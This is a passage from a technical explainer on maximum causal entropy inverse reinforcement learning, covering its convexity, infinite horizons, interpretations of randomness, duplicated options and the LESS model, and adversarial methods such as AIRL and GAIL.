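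If the demonstrations follow the assumed dynamics, the values of later states cancel on average, as in the worst-case theorem, and only the rewards and the first value survive:

$$L(w) = w \cdot \mu_E - \mathbb{E}\big[V_0(s_0)\big] = -g(w)$$

So maximising the likelihood and minimising the dual are the same problem. In the one-state example, $L(w) = 0.8w - \log(1 + e^w)$, which is highest at $w = \ln 4$.

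The equivalence is limited when $\gamma$ is below 1, because $L$ is then not an ordinary log likelihood. The factor $\gamma^t$ gives later choices less influence. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the choice at step 20 counts 12% as much as the choice at step 0. Counting all choices equally would generally give different reward weights.

The other condition is that the demonstrations follow the dynamics on average, which a small sample may not do. In the risky path example, a safe route always reaches the goal and a shortcut ends in a pit half the time. If a demonstrator takes the safe route nine times and the shortcut once, and the shortcut happens to reach the goal, the recorded features are ten arrivals and no falls. Only an agent that never takes the shortcut matches them on average, so feature matching lowers the pit's reward without limit. The likelihood depends only on the choices. Since one in ten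 was the shortcut, the likelihood is highest when the shortcut's expected return is $\ln 9$ below that of the safe route, which puts the pit's reward 4.4 below the goal's. Ziebart and colleagues avoid the mismatch by also computing the demonstrator's features under the assumed dynamics. The one shortcut then counts as half an arrival and half a fall, so feature matching and maximum likelihood agree again.

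The likelihood view also extends to rewards that are not linear in known features, such as neural networks. If $r_w(s,a)$ is any differentiable function of its parameters, the gradient becomes

$$\nabla L(w) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla_w r_w(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla_w r_w(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

and steps 1 to 3 work as before. Gleave and Toyer note that this version loses the justification from maximum entropy and feature matching, although it seems to work well in practice. There is no longer a fixed list of features whose averages the policy must match, so the worst-case guarantee from the previous section has nothing to apply to.

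The search itself can also fail when the reward is not linear. With a linear reward, $L$ has no false peaks or flat spots away from its maximum. But if the reward for the first action in the one-state example is $w^2$ instead of $w$, the gradient is $2w$ times the difference between 0.8 and the predicted share. This is zero at $w = 0$, so an algorithm that started there would never move, even though the model still predicts an even split.

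### Whether the problem is convex

Convexity determines whether the lowest upper bound $g(w)$ equals the highest entropy that a matching policy can reach. If the two differed, the policy from the dual problem might not match the demonstrator's features. Ziebart and colleagues base their derivation on the convexity of the original problem. Gleave and Toyer write that the same problem is not convex in general, although they then use the standard method for convex problems. Both statements are correct because they refer to different variables.

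For example, suppose a shopper enters a shop with probability $x$ and, once inside, buys something with probability $y$. The only feature is a purchase, and the demonstrator makes one on 36% of trips, so a matching policy needs $xy = 0.36$. Both $x = y = 0.6$ and $x = 0.9$, $y = 0.4$ satisfy this, but their average, $x = 0.75$, $y = 0.5$, does not, because it gives $xy = 0.375$. The set of matching policies is therefore not convex, which is what Gleave and Toyer mean.

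Now describe each policy by how often it does each thing. The first policy enters on 60% of trips and buys on 36%, and the second enters on 90% and buys on 36%. The average enters on 75% and buys on 36%, so it still matches. It corresponds to a real policy, with $x = 0.75$ and $y = 0.48$. The general name for these frequencies is the occupancy measure, $\rho(s,a)$, which is the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Feature expectations are linear in $\rho$. The dynamics also impose only linear constraints, namely that for each state $s$,

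$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) = P(s_0 = s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} T(s \mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a')$$

Ho and Ermon prove that causal entropy, written in these variables, is strictly concave:

$$\bar H(\rho) = -\sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a) \log \frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \rho(s,a')}$$

Maximising a concave function under linear constraints is a convex problem, so there is no duality gap. In the one-state example, $g(\ln 4) = \log 5 - 0.8 \ln 4 \approx 0.50$, which equals the entropy of an 80–20 split. Because the objective is strictly concave, only one occupancy measure is optimal. Each occupancy measure corresponds to a single policy, although *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that this holds only on the states the agent can reach.

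Ziebart and colleagues used a third set of variables, the causally conditioned probabilities of whole action sequences. In the shop example, the probability of entering and then buying is a single variable in this set, but it is the product of two of the policy's action probabilities. Anahtarci and colleagues confirm that the problem is convex in these variables too.

The difference has little effect on the algorithm, which searches over $w$. For a linear reward, $g$ is a maximum of functions that are each linear in $w$, so it is convex in $w$ whichever variables describe the policy. Gradient descent with suitable step sizes therefore approaches the minimum of $g$.

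### Infinite horizons

Many tasks have no natural last step. Anahtarci and colleagues explain that action sequences are not useful variables for these tasks, because the probability of an infinite sequence is a product of infinitely many factors below 1. In *Infinite time horizon maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, Bloem and Bambos (2014) instead maximised the discounted sum of the entropies of the individual choices. In *Infinite Time Horizon Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Bloem and Bambos (2018) showed that this problem and a version that uses the long-run average entropy per step both have convex forms.

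With an infinite horizon, the same endless future lies ahead at every step, so the soft values lose their subscript $t$ and the policy is stationary, meaning that it depends only on the state. There is no last step to start from, so soft value iteration begins with any guess for $V$ and applies the two equations repeatedly. Suppose that the guess is wrong by at most $d$ in every state. Each Q-value is then wrong by at most $\gamma d$. A log-sum-exp never changes by more than the largest change among its inputs, so the new $V$ is also wrong by at most $\gamma d$. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, and the values converge to a single solution from any starting point. At $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 sweeps reduce the error a hundredfold. The argument needs a $\gamma$ below 1 in the recursion, although the version that Anahtarci and colleagues print for this case omits $\gamma$.

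With an infinite horizon, ending the trajectory at the goal can make the agent less likely to go there, because it collects no entropy afterwards. In the small grid with the puddle, choosing evenly among four actions gives an entropy of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ per step. Over an infinite future with $\gamma = 0.9$, this adds up to 13.9, which is more than the reward of 10 for reaching the goal. If the trajectory ends at the goal, solving the soft equations gives the dry cell above it a value of 11.6. Staying in that cell for another step is worth $0.9 \times 11.6 \approx 10.4$, so the agent moves down towards the goal with a probability of only 0.22, compared with 0.25 if it chose at random.

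The probability of moving down rises to 0.76 if the goal leads to an absorbing state, where the agent stays forever, earns no further reward and can still choose among four actions that have no effect. The rewards are the same in both cases, but the agent can now gain entropy in every state.

Gleave and Toyer recommend treating finished demonstrations as if they continued in an absorbing state, with a reward that the algorithm learns. They warn that many implementations implicitly fix this reward at zero. This choice alone can determine whether an algorithm appears to work. They cite an experiment by Kostrikov and colleagues with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, in which a constant positive reward until the robot fell was enough to produce behaviour that looked competent. An IRL algorithm whose rewards happened to be positive would therefore seem to have learned from the demonstrations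 when it had not. Gleave and Toyer advise comparing algorithms on tasks of fixed length.

Anahtarci and colleagues applied the infinite-horizon method to mean-field games, in which each member of a very large population responds to the distribution of everyone else's states. In their simplest example, computers can be healthy or infected, and their owners can pay for repairs. In the equilibrium used for the demonstrations, owners of healthy computers did nothing 61% of the time and owners of infected ones always repaired them. The fitted policy gave 60.9% and 100%. This match confirms that the algorithm solves its optimisation problem but is weak evidence that MCE recovers behaviour in general. As Anahtarci and colleagues acknowledge, the features in this example nearly determine the policy, and other features could give a quite different policy. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning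 for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) uses the same convex form for populations whose members care about their long-run average reward.

### The first experiments

Ziebart and colleagues tested the model in 2010 on keeping a simulated helicopter hovering in place. The states and actions were continuous, the dynamics were linear with random disturbances, and the unknown cost was quadratic in the state and action. In this setting the soft Q-value is also quadratic, so soft value iteration has an exact solution and the MCE policy is a normal distribution centred on the best action.

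They computed an optimal controller, added noise to its actions and recorded five flights of 100 time steps each. They then fitted two cost functions to these flights, one with MCE and one with maximum margin planning, an older method that looks for a cost function under which the demonstrations beat all alternatives by a margin. They built the optimal controller for each fitted cost and measured its performance on the true cost. The controller from maximum margin planning performed poorly because no cost function makes such noisy flights optimal. The MCE controller performed better than the demonstrations.

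Here the learner outperforms its demonstrator because the cost is quadratic. The MCE policy matches the average squares and products of the demonstrated states and actions, so it has the same true cost as the demonstrations. The final controller keeps the mean of that policy and drops its noise. With linear dynamics, noise can only add to a quadratic cost that penalises deviations.

This guarantee does not hold for other problems. In the one-state example, suppose the first action is a mistake with a true reward of −1, and the other action has a true reward of 0. The demonstrator makes the mistake 80% of the time and gets −0.8 on average, while an agent that optimises the fitted reward makes it every time and gets −1.

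The setup of the helicopter test also favoured MCE. The simulator supplied the true dynamics, the true cost belonged to the family the algorithm searched, and the demonstrator was an optimal controller with added noise, which is close to what the model assumes.

The pursuit game from the previous section was a harder test of the fitting procedure, because each agent's best behaviour depends on what the others do. Ziebart and colleagues had to learn the preferences and policies of all three agents. Maximising the agents' joint entropy is not a convex problem, because the expected features contain products of different agents' policies. They therefore fitted one agent at a time while holding the others fixed, which might not give the best result. They had chosen the true preferences themselves, but they measured only how well the model predicted actions, which does not show how close the fitted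 preferences came to the true ones.

A third experiment simulated a mechanic who tested and replaced parts of a car that would not start, but could not see which parts had failed. The MCE model predicted the mechanic's next action better than a model that counted how often each action had occurred, even when the MCE model had a tenth as much training data. The counting model was a weak baseline because it used no information about how the car worked. The mechanic was a fairer test than the helicopter's controller because its actions came from a rule other than the MCE rule. The simulation added normally distributed noise to the optimal value of each action and chose the action with the highest total.

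## What the model assumes about the demonstrator

Soft value iteration turns a reward into action probabilities, but only for a particular kind of demonstrator. This table lists what the MCE model takes for granted, with an example of someone who breaks each assumption:

| Assumption | Someone who breaks it |
|---|---|
| One reward function explains every demonstration | A taxi driver who hurries in the morning and saves fuel in the afternoon |
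| Demonstrator and observer both know the true dynamics | A driver who wrongly believes that a bridge has closed |
| The demonstrator discounts at a constant rate, which the observer knows | A saver who always plans to start next month |
| Only the average return matters | A commuter who takes a slower road to avoid a small chance of a long jam |
| Demonstrator and observer both see the full state | A driver who hears traffic news that the observer lacks |
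| The demonstrator plans with its own later randomness in mind | A dieter who buys biscuits, sure of eating only one |
| One rationality coefficient applies everywhere | A shopper who picks yoghurt in a hurry and a car with care |
| Demonstrations are independent | A commuter whose trips all pass a friend's house |

Gleave and Toyer assume that the demonstrator acts in the same MDP that the observer uses and has accurate beliefs about its dynamics. Economists call accurate beliefs "rational expectations". Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a strong assumption. They cite a study of professional tennis that attributes suboptimal serving to players' distorted beliefs about their chances. The reward in tennis is obvious, so researchers can hold it fixed and infer the beliefs. Because IRL holds the beliefs fixed, it would have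 to explain the same serves by inferring a strange reward. Algorithms that learn from recorded transitions without specifying the dynamics make the same assumption implicitly.

People often violate the model's assumptions about discounting and risk. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point to extensive evidence that hyperbolic discounting describes people better than discounting at a constant rate. A hyperbolic discounter is most impatient over short delays, and so tends to abandon plans made in advance when the time comes to act on them. Skalse and Abate also note that people are often sensitive to risk.

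The model can be used even when the demonstrator cannot observe everything. The simulated mechanic in the previous section, for example, could not see which parts had failed. In such cases Ziebart and colleagues instead require perfect recall, meaning that the demonstrator never forgets an earlier observation that still matters.

To show the rationality coefficient $\beta$ explicitly, the equations of the MCE model become

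$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a e^{\beta Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))}$$

The previous section set $\beta$ to 1 without restricting the model. Doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves behaviour unchanged, so demonstrations cannot separate $\beta$ from the scale of the rewards. But the model does assume that $\beta$ is the same for every choice, which is restrictive. Suppose the shopper picks the better yoghurt 73% of the time and the better car 73% of the time, but $\beta$ is 1 for yoghurt and 5 for cars. The log odds are 1 in both cases, so the true differences in reward are 1 for yoghurt and 0.2 for cars. An observer who assumes a single $\beta$ would conclude that the two differences are equal.

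Independence matters because the likelihood multiplies the evidence from separate demonstrations. Suppose a trip past the friend's house is twice as probable for a commuter who likes that road as for one who doesn't. If the trips are treated as independent, ten of them favour a liking for the road by 1,024 to 1. But if the commuter made all ten because of the friend, the last nine add almost no evidence to the first.

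### An example with ten worthless actions

The assumption about later randomness is what separates the MCE model from the Boltzmann-rational model. Suppose an agent can take action $a$, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the trajectory. It can also take action $b$, which gives nothing but leads to a second choice among ten actions. Each of those also gives nothing and ends the trajectory. With $\beta = 1$ and no discounting, the two models disagree about which action is more likely:

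| Model | Value of $a$ | Value of $b$ | Probability of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCE | 1 | $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ | $10/(10+e) \approx 0.79$ |
| Boltzmann-rational | 1 | 0 | $1/(1+e) \approx 0.27$ |

After $b$, both agents would choose evenly among the ten actions. The MCE agent counts the entropy of that later choice, $\ln 10$, as part of the value of $b$. The Boltzmann-rational agent values $b$ as if it would act optimally afterwards, so the later choice adds nothing, because all ten actions have zero value.

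The difference shrinks as $\beta$ grows, because reward then counts for more relative to entropy. At $\beta = 5$ the probabilities of $b$ are about 0.06 and 0.007.

The two models can also lead an observer to different conclusions from the same behaviour. If a demonstrator picks $b$ half the time, an observer using the Boltzmann-rational model concludes that $a$ is worth no more than each of the ten later actions, while one using the MCE model concludes that it is worth 2.30 more.

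An MCE agent anticipates its later randomness but never treats it as a risk. Suppose $b$ leads instead to one action worth 3 and nine worth 0. At $\beta = 1$, both the Boltzmann-rational agent and the MCE agent would then pick the good action 69% of the time, for an average reward of 2.07. An agent that expected to choose badly sometimes, and gained nothing from doing so, would value $b$ at 2.07. The Boltzmann-rational agent values it at 3 and the MCE agent at 3.37. In the MCE model, extra options always raise the value of a state, even if they are all bad.

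### Four readings of the randomness

Whether that makes sense depends on what the randomness stands for. In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues suggested that the agent may act on information the observer lacks, or that its way of deciding may be intrinsically random. Other researchers have interpreted the same formula as representing the effort of thinking, or as describing the observer rather than the agent.

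These readings lead to different advice. Suppose someone drinks tea on 80% of mornings and coffee on 20%, and a machine has to prepare the drink. With $\beta = 1$, the fitted reward for tea is higher than the reward for coffee by $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$.

**Mistakes.** Gleave and Toyer say that the entropy bonus lets the model treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes. On this reading, the coefficient measures competence, and the machine should make tea every day because the coffee mornings were errors. This reading is common but fits the MCE model poorly, since a person who foresees mistakes has no reason to value the junction described above at 3.37. It fits the Boltzmann-rational model better, although a Boltzmann-rational agent doesn't foresee its errors. Rawat and Rust say that IRL methods using the Boltzmann-rational model treat random choice as optimisation error.

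**Influences the observer can't see.** This reading comes from economics and predates IRL. In 1987 John Rust published a model of how the maintenance manager of a bus company decided when to replace engines. The records showed each bus's mileage, but the manager could have known other things, such as how an engine sounded. Economists call such models dynamic discrete choice models.

In such a model, the reward for an action is $r(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$, where $\varepsilon(a)$ is a shock that the agent sees before choosing. The agent always takes the action with the highest $Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$. Its choices look random only because the observer can't see the shocks.

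Getting the MCE formulas out of this takes some strong assumptions. The shocks must add to the reward, and each action's shock must be an independent draw from an extreme value (Gumbel) distribution with mean zero and a common scale $\sigma$. The agent must also get new shocks at every step, which depend on earlier events only through the current state and have no effect on what happens next. The probability that an action comes out on top is then proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}$, and the expected value of the best action is

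$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \big(Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)\big)\Big] = \sigma \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}$$

These are the equations of soft value iteration with $\beta = 1/\sigma$. Rawat and Rust call the two models "nearly isomorphic". The entropy bonus equals the average reward that the agent collects from influences the observer can't see. When the agent chooses action $a$ in state $s$, the average shock for that action is $-\sigma\log\pi(a \mid s)$, and averaging this over all choices gives $\sigma$ times the entropy.

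This explains how the ten actions that the observer records as worthless can still have value to the agent. An agent who reaches them sees a shock for each action and takes the action with the largest one, which is worth 2.30 on average.

The coefficient now depends on how much the observer is missing, not on how rational the manager is. The standard deviation of each shock is about $1.28/\beta$, so recording how the engines sounded would raise $\beta$ without any change in the manager.

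In the tea example, the machine should now let the person choose, because free choice is worth $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ a morning, compared with 1.39 for tea every morning. On mornings when the person chooses coffee, the shock to coffee averages 1.61, enough to outweigh tea's usual advantage.

Rawat and Rust acknowledge that the assumptions about the shocks are restrictive and made largely for ease of computation. Normally distributed shocks, for example, give no simple formula. The model also doesn't allow for a manager who knows that one engine is unusually sturdy, because that knowledge would influence the decision every month. Methods for persistent shocks exist, but they require much more computation.

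Rawat and Rust also question why anyone would care about the entropy of their own choices. They cite Matějka and McKay (2015) for one possible reason, which is that learning about the options takes effort. In that model, a person first decides how much to learn, with the effort measured by entropy, and then chooses. The resulting choice probabilities take the exponential form, with a high coefficient when learning takes little effort. The tea drinker may be making a quick guess about which drink suits the day, and a machine that could find out with less effort should do so instead of copying the 80–20 split.

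Matějka and McKay's model covers a single choice. Extending it to a sequence of choices requires tracking what the agent has learned so far, which the MCE model doesn't do.

A simpler version penalizes the agent for effort, measured by how far its choices depart from choosing evenly. With $n$ actions, entropy is $\log n$ minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from an even choice, so the MCE model appears to apply a penalty of $1/\beta$ per unit of divergence. But it also adds a bonus of $(\log n)/\beta$ for arriving in a state with $n$ actions. This bonus has no effect on the agent's choices if every state has the same number of actions and every trajectory has the same length. In the ten-actions example, it raises the probability of choosing $b$ from 0.27, the value under the effort penalty alone, to 0.79.

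The MCE model can also be read as a cautious forecast of the agent's decisions, with no assumption about how the agent makes them. This reading is closest to the original derivation, in which Ziebart and colleagues looked for the "least committed" distribution that fits the known facts. They write that the utilities in their model should be interpreted as potentials for inferring a distribution over decisions. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* also describes the MCE policy as the "least biased explanation of the data". On this reading, the coefficient is just part of the size of the weights needed to match the demonstrator's averages. Someone could use the forecast to decide how much tea and coffee to buy, but not to decide what to serve.

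When all the interpretations give the same action probabilities, demonstrations alone can't show which is right, but other evidence might. For example, giving someone more time to choose should reduce mistakes, but it wouldn't change a taste for coffee on cold mornings.

### Duplicated options

An old objection to all models of this exponential form is that duplicating one option lowers the probability they give to the others. Suppose a commuter likes driving and taking a red bus equally, so the model gives each a probability of 1/2. If the bus company adds a blue bus that differs only in colour, the model gives each of the three options 1/3. A sensible forecast would leave driving at 1/2 and split the rest between the buses.

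The economist Gérard Debreu raised the problem in 1960, in a review of a book by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, whose theory of choice also makes the ratio between the probabilities of two options depend only on those two options. In dynamic discrete choice, the error arises because the model draws an independent shock for each bus, which gives the commuter two chances of a good reason to take a bus. In reality, anything that favours the red bus, such as rain, also favours the blue one.

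Researchers have criticised how both models treat duplicates that appear later in a trajectory, as in the earlier example of a road that forks. Rawat and Rust object that the Boltzmann-rational model favours routes with fewer branches, while Mai and colleagues object that the MCE model favours routes with more. Each objection is right in some cases. A large bonus for reaching the ten worthless actions is reasonable if they are ten different restaurants, but not if they are ten doors into the same empty room.

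The problem is hard to avoid in robotics, where an arm can follow a continuum of slightly different paths. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed a model that gives less weight to trajectories that resemble many others:

$$P(\tau) \propto \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} s(\tau, \tau')}$$

Here $R(\tau)$ is the trajectory's total reward, and $s(\tau, \tau')$ measures how similar the features of two trajectories are. The similarity can be scaled to equal 1 when the features are identical, and it falls towards 0 as they differ more. In the bus example, the car is similar only to itself, so its denominator is 1. Each bus is identical to the other, so its denominator is 2. The car therefore has probability 1/2, and each bus has probability 1/4. If the similarity between the buses were 0.5, their denominators would be 1.5 and the car's probability would be 0.43.

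Bobu and colleagues tested this with 77 people recruited online, who chose a route around an obstacle in a grid. One group saw one good route on the left and one on the right, and 47.5% went left. The other group saw the same left route and three similar routes on the right. The standard model predicted that 23% of them would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. The real figure was 41%. (Their standard model gives probabilities to whole trajectories, so on this grid it matches the MCE model, although they call it "Boltzmann".)

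The result differed statistically significantly from the standard prediction but not from the LESS prediction. But the second group had only 37 people, so the 41% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Neither model predicted a preference for one of the three routes on the right.

Similarity affects inference as well as prediction. Under the standard model, a demonstration is strong evidence about the reward when it has few close alternatives and weak evidence when it has many, because those alternatives would have been almost as good. LESS largely removes this difference. In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, the observer gave the correct reward a higher probability when it used the model that had generated the data. LESS is therefore an improvement only if people choose the way it assumes.

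Bobu and colleagues also asked 12 people to guide a robot arm that carried a coffee mug, for example while keeping it away from a laptop. No computer can list every path of such an arm, so the observer has to compare each demonstration with a random sample of paths. In the laptop task, inferences from a single demonstration varied less from sample to sample under LESS when the samples had 10, 30 or 100 paths. With 300 or 1,000 paths there was no significant difference. But when the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, inferences varied more under LESS. Nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so the experiment measured how consistent the inferences were, not how accurate.

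LESS also needs someone to choose the features that define similarity. Because it scores whole trajectories, it doesn't give an agent a rule for choosing one action at a time in a random environment.

Another reply keeps the step-by-step form of the MCE model but changes what counts as random. Ziebart and colleagues, in their work on human behaviour, maximised entropy relative to an "uncontrolled" distribution over trajectories, the product of transition probabilities that Snoswell and colleagues also used. That distribution weights all actions equally, including duplicates. The natural extension is to add a reference policy $\pi_0(a \mid s)$, which describes what the agent would do if it had no preferences, and to charge the agent for departing from it. The equations become

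$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\, e^{\beta Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\, e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))}$$

With reference probabilities of 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus, painting a bus no longer changes the probability of choosing the car. The soft value also can't exceed the value of the best action, so a state with ten actions of value zero has a soft value of zero. If the reference probabilities are uniform in every state, the probability of $b$ is 0.27.

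The reference is hard to choose. An even split among all available actions would still give the car 1/3, so someone has to decide which options count as the same. Estimating the reference from past behaviour is also a problem, because that behaviour already reflects the preferences the observer wants to infer. For example, the tea drinker's 80–20 split implies that tea is worth 1.39 more than coffee if the reference is even, but implies no preference if the reference is the drinker's own 80–20 habit.

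## Fitting rewards when the environment is large or unknown

The exact algorithm sweeps through every state twice for each change to the reward weights, and it requires the probability of every transition. Neither is feasible for most robots. An arm with seven joints, each described by 100 angles and 100 speeds, has $10^{28}$ states, and nobody has a complete table of what each motor command does in each state.

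The difficult part of the gradient is the term that averages over trajectories from the MCE policy for the current reward. An agent could learn that policy by trial and error without knowing the dynamics, but Gleave and Toyer point out that relearning it after every change to the reward would take an enormous amount of computation.

### From planning to sampling

The first extensions changed the form of the reward but kept the planning step. In 2015 Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network, which could learn rewards from images in grid worlds. Fu, Luo and Levine note in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that Wulfmeier and colleagues tested it only in domains simple enough for value iteration.

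In 2016 Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced guided cost learning, which avoids full planning. It draws trajectories from some convenient policy and reweights them, a technique called importance sampling. In a deterministic environment, the model gives each trajectory $\tau$ a probability proportional to $e^{R(\tau)}$, where $R(\tau)$ is its return. If $q(\tau)$ is the probability of drawing $\tau$, the average of any quantity $F$ under the model is

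$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[F] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_q[w(\tau)F(\tau)]}{\mathbb{E}_q[w(\tau)]}, \qquad w(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{q(\tau)}$$

This is correct for any $q$ that can produce every trajectory, but a poor choice of $q$ makes it useless in practice. Suppose there are two trajectories, with returns of 2 and 0, so the model gives the better one a probability of 0.88. If $q$ produces the better one only 1% of the time, 37% of batches of 100 samples won't contain it, and its estimated probability in those batches will be zero.

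Guided cost learning therefore improves $q$ after each change to the reward by running a few steps of reinforcement learning to raise the expected return plus entropy of $q$. It can stop well short of the best policy because the weights correct for the remaining difference. According to Gleave and Toyer, the method also needed several tricks to work, including mixing $q$ with an approximation of the demonstrator's own trajectories.

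### Adversarial IRL

Later in 2016, Finn and other colleagues recast this procedure as a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator produces samples and a discriminator estimates the probability that a sample is real. Training alternates between making the discriminator more accurate and adjusting the generator so that the discriminator gives its samples a higher probability of being real. Here the real samples are demonstrations and the generator is a policy.

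Fu and colleagues implemented this proposal, with a discriminator that judged whole trajectories, and found that it learned well only on the simplest of four tasks. Their own method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), judges one action at a time:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the current policy, whose probabilities the algorithm can look up, and $f$ is a neural network that it learns. The policy's reward for each action is

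$$\log D(s,a) - \log\big(1 - D(s,a)\big) = f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

On average, the second term adds up to the policy's causal entropy, so the policy maximises expected return under $f$ plus this entropy, as in the MCE model.

If training succeeds, the policy ends up identical to the demonstrator's policy $\pi_E$. The best discriminator can then do no better than guess, so $D = 1/2$ everywhere, which requires $e^{f(s,a)} = \pi_E(a \mid s)$. For an MCE demonstrator, this means

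$$f(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

This difference is called the soft advantage. In the one-state example, where the demonstrator chooses the first action 80% of the time, $f$ is $\ln 0.8 \approx -0.22$ for the first action and $\ln 0.2 \approx -1.61$ for the second. The gap is 1.39, which matches the weight from the exact algorithm.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, trains a policy against a discriminator much as AIRL does, but its discriminator is an unrestricted network. At the optimum, that network also outputs 1/2 everywhere, which leaves no usable reward. AIRL still has a reward at the optimum because its discriminator's formula contains $\pi$ explicitly, so the output is 1/2 only if $f$ equals $\log \pi_E$.

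The soft advantage is a poor reward to reuse elsewhere, though, because it includes the value of the next state under the old dynamics. If a wall moves, an agent that maximises the old advantage still tries to take the old route. Fu and colleagues therefore split the network into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The terms in $h$ are potential shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. $h$ is meant to absorb the values and leave the reward in $g$. Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, and every pair of states is linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them.

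"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested reward recovery in random environments with 16 states. When the learned reward depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward, which still produced optimal behaviour after the dynamics changed. When the reward could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage, and optimizing it under the new dynamics did little better than acting at random.

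In a harder test, AIRL learned a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" running forwards. The researchers then shrank and disabled two of the ant's legs. An agent trained on the state-only reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130, compared with 316 for an agent trained on the true reward. GAIL's policy, transferred unchanged, scored −59. On ordinary imitation tasks with 50 demonstrations each, AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well. On one of those tasks, a running robot called Half-Cheetah, the state-only restriction cut AIRL's score from 1,840 to 892.

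### What the approximations assume

Guided cost learning uses the 2008 formula, so it also overestimates the chance of good luck in a random environment. The formula's transition probabilities also appear in $q(\tau)$, so they cancel in the ratio. This lets the algorithm run without knowing the dynamics, but it also makes the overestimate easy to miss. In the risky path example, with a $q$ that tries each route half the time, the reweighted samples give the shortcut a probability of 1/3, the same as in the 2008 model.

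Random dynamics affect AIRL less. If $f$ depends only on the state and action, its optimum is $\log \pi_E$ whether or not the dynamics are random. This fits Freire and colleagues' results on the risky path task.

Splitting $f$ to recover the reward depends on the environment being deterministic. The shortcut sometimes leads to the goal and sometimes to the pit, but $\log \pi_E$ for taking it is a single number. For $f$ to match that number in both cases, $h$ would have to be the same for the goal and the pit, although their true values differ by 101. Fu and colleagues describe $f$ in random environments as a single-sample estimate of the advantage.

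The linking condition is also stricter than it looks. Gleave and Toyer give the example of a grid coloured like a chessboard, where every action moves to a neighbouring cell. The cells reachable in one move from any given cell are all the same colour, so no white cell is linked to a black one. Adding an action that leaves the agent in place fixes this. Fu and colleagues state that all the environments in their experiments meet the condition, but Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard robot simulations do.

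Even in a deterministic world, training is not guaranteed to reach the optimum. Gleave and Toyer show that the discriminator's gradient matches the maximum entropy gradient when $f$ is already the soft advantage for some reward, but $f$ may never satisfy that condition during training.

Adversarial methods are also prone to the problem from the Hopper experiment, where the sign of the reward alone could produce the right behaviour. Gleave and Toyer call this termination bias. Two common ways to reward a policy for fooling a discriminator are $-\log(1-D)$, which is always positive, and $\log D$, which is always negative. Suppose the discriminator has learned nothing and outputs 1/2 everywhere. The first formula gives a reward of 0.69 per step, so the agent learns to keep the episode going, which is most of what a walking robot has to do. The second gives a reward of −0.69 per step, so the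 agent learns to finish quickly, which helps if the episode ends at a goal. If the sign is wrong for the task, the same algorithm might never succeed.

AIRL adds the two formulas, so its reward can be positive or negative. But its loss leaves out the absorbing state, so it cannot learn that state's reward.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Adversarial training is often unstable because the policy and the discriminator are each trained against the other, which keeps changing. A simpler alternative, maximum-likelihood IRL, assumes an MCE demonstrator and alternates one round of policy improvement with one gradient step on the reward. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses the same demonstrator model and aims to guarantee that no step lowers the likelihood of the demonstrations.

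Their idea is to judge a new reward $r$ without finding its policy. They replace the true log likelihood $L(r)$ with a surrogate, $L_{\text{old}}(r)$, which compares the demonstrator's return with that of the old policy, and they prove that

$$L(r) \ge L_{\text{old}}(r) - C \max_{s,a} |r(s,a) - r_{\text{old}}(s,a)|$$

for a constant $C$. The two sides are equal at the old reward, so choosing the $r$ that maximises the right-hand side can never reduce the likelihood, provided that the algorithm finds the exact policy for each reward.

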